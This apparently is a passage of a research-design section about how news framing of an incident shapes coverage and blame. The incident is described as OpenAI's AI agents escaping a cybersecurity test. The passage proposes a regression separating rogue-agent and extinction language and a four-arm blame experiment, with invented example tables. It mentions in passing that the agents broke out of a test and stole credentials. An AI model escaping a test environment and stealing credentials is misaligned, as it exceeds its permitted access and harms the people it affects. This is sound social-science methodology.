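Lₜ = a + b₁Rₜ + b₂Eₜ + cTₜ + d₁t + d₂t² + wₜ + uₜ

The variable t is the number of days since the start. On day t, L is the number of stories that name a lapse, R is the number that use rogue-agent language, E is the number that use extinction language, and T is the total number of stories about the incident. The terms in t and t² allow for a gradual rise or fall in coverage of lapses, and w adjusts for the day of the week. The starting level is a, and u is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

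The most important results are the coefficients b₁ and b₂. Because the equation holds the day's total constant, b₁ gives the change in lapse stories when one story with rogue-agent language replaces one without it. A value of zero would mean no displacement, and a negative value would be consistent with displacement. The coefficient b₂ measures the same change for extinction language, so the equation can separate the two framings that critics often combine.

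Here are four invented days on which nobody mentioned extinction:

| Day | All stories | Stories with rogue-agent language | Stories that name a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 17 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 14 |
| C | 100 | 40 | 38 |
| D | 100 | 60 | 32 |

Days A and B have the same total, but day B has ten more rogue-agent stories and three fewer lapse stories. Days C and D differ by 20 rogue-agent stories and six lapse stories, again in opposite directions. In both pairs b₁ is −0.3. If the researcher left out the total, each extra rogue-agent story would seem to go with about 0.4 more lapse stories, because busy days have more stories of every kind.

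A negative b₁ would not by itself show that rogue-agent language reduces the number of stories about lapses, because that language may also increase total coverage. In the same example, c is 0.5, so each additional story of any kind goes with half a lapse story. Suppose the idea of escaped machines is newsworthy enough that an editor runs an extra story instead of replacing one. The net change in lapse stories is then 0.5 − 0.3, a gain of 0.2. The mix of coverage would be worse, but there would be more stories about lapses. The researcher should therefore also estimate whether rogue-agent language raises the total number of stories.

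Using shares instead of counts would be a mistake, because the share of stories about lapses can fall even when their number stays the same. Suppose outlets publish ten lapse stories every day, along with ten rogue-agent stories on Monday and 30 on Tuesday. If no story belongs to both groups, the lapse share falls from 50 per cent (10 of 20) to 25 per cent (10 of 40). When every story must belong to one group or the other, the two shares always add up to 100 per cent, so one has to fall whenever the other rises. Coders should therefore be able to give a story both codes. If they had to choose one, holding the total number of stories constant would produce a similar negative relation.

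If Jang and Park used proportions in their Sewol study, the same arithmetic could have created some of the displacement they found. If they used counts, not controlling for total coverage probably hid some displacement, because busy news days would have raised coverage of both targets.

The researcher could test whether displacement is strongest early by estimating b₁ separately for the days before and after August 26, and counting only lapses that were public by July 21. The equation should also allow for a jump on the date of OpenAI's report, because a smooth trend would not capture the sudden release of facts.

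None of this would prove that one kind of story displaced another, because editors who distrust AI companies may both avoid the word "rogue" and look for lapses. A better test would use something that changed reporters' language without changing the facts. In September, according to Columbia Journalism Review, the Associated Press warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". Outlets that follow its advice might have dropped rogue-agent language sooner than others, and their coverage could be compared. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the Associated Press also told reporters to explain who had built a system, which could lead them directly to the company's lapses.

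### An experiment on blame and penalties

An experiment could vary the size of the harm and the named actor independently. Each participant would read one of four articles about the same break-in by AI agents. Two would describe only stolen credentials and repair costs, and the other two would add a warning that such agents might one day cause human extinction. Within each pair, one article would say that the agents had escaped a test and the other that the company had let them out of it.

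Participants would separately rate the blame that the agents, the company, its executives and the manager of the test each deserved, from 0 to 100. They would also say whether they supported a fine, an order to suspend tests, and a shorter deadline for disclosure. Suppose the company's average blame came out like this:

| | Stolen credentials only | Extinction warning added |
|---|---|---|
| Company named as the actor | 80 | 84 |
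| Agents named as the actor | 70 | 66 |

In this invented example, naming the agents instead of the company lowers the company's blame by 10 points without the extinction warning and by 18 points with it. The warning raises the company's blame by 4 points when the article names the company and lowers it by 4 when the article names the agents, so its average effect is zero. A researcher who reported only that average would wrongly conclude that the warning did not matter, when it increases how much naming the agents protects the company from blame.

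Finding such a pattern takes a large sample. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 800 participants would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point average effect of naming the actor. Detecting a five-point difference in that effect with and without the warning would take about 3,100 participants.

Half the participants in each group should read about the ignored alerts and half should not, because people blame a careless developer heavily once they know about the carelessness. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, calls the rogue-agent account a distraction from OpenAI's neglect of basic engineering practices. To test that complaint, the researcher could ask participants who had not read about the alerts to choose one witness for a short hearing.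 If those who read about escaped agents were more likely than the others to choose an expert on the model over the manager who ran the test, the framing would have shifted their attention from the test's management to the model, even if they still wanted to fine the company.
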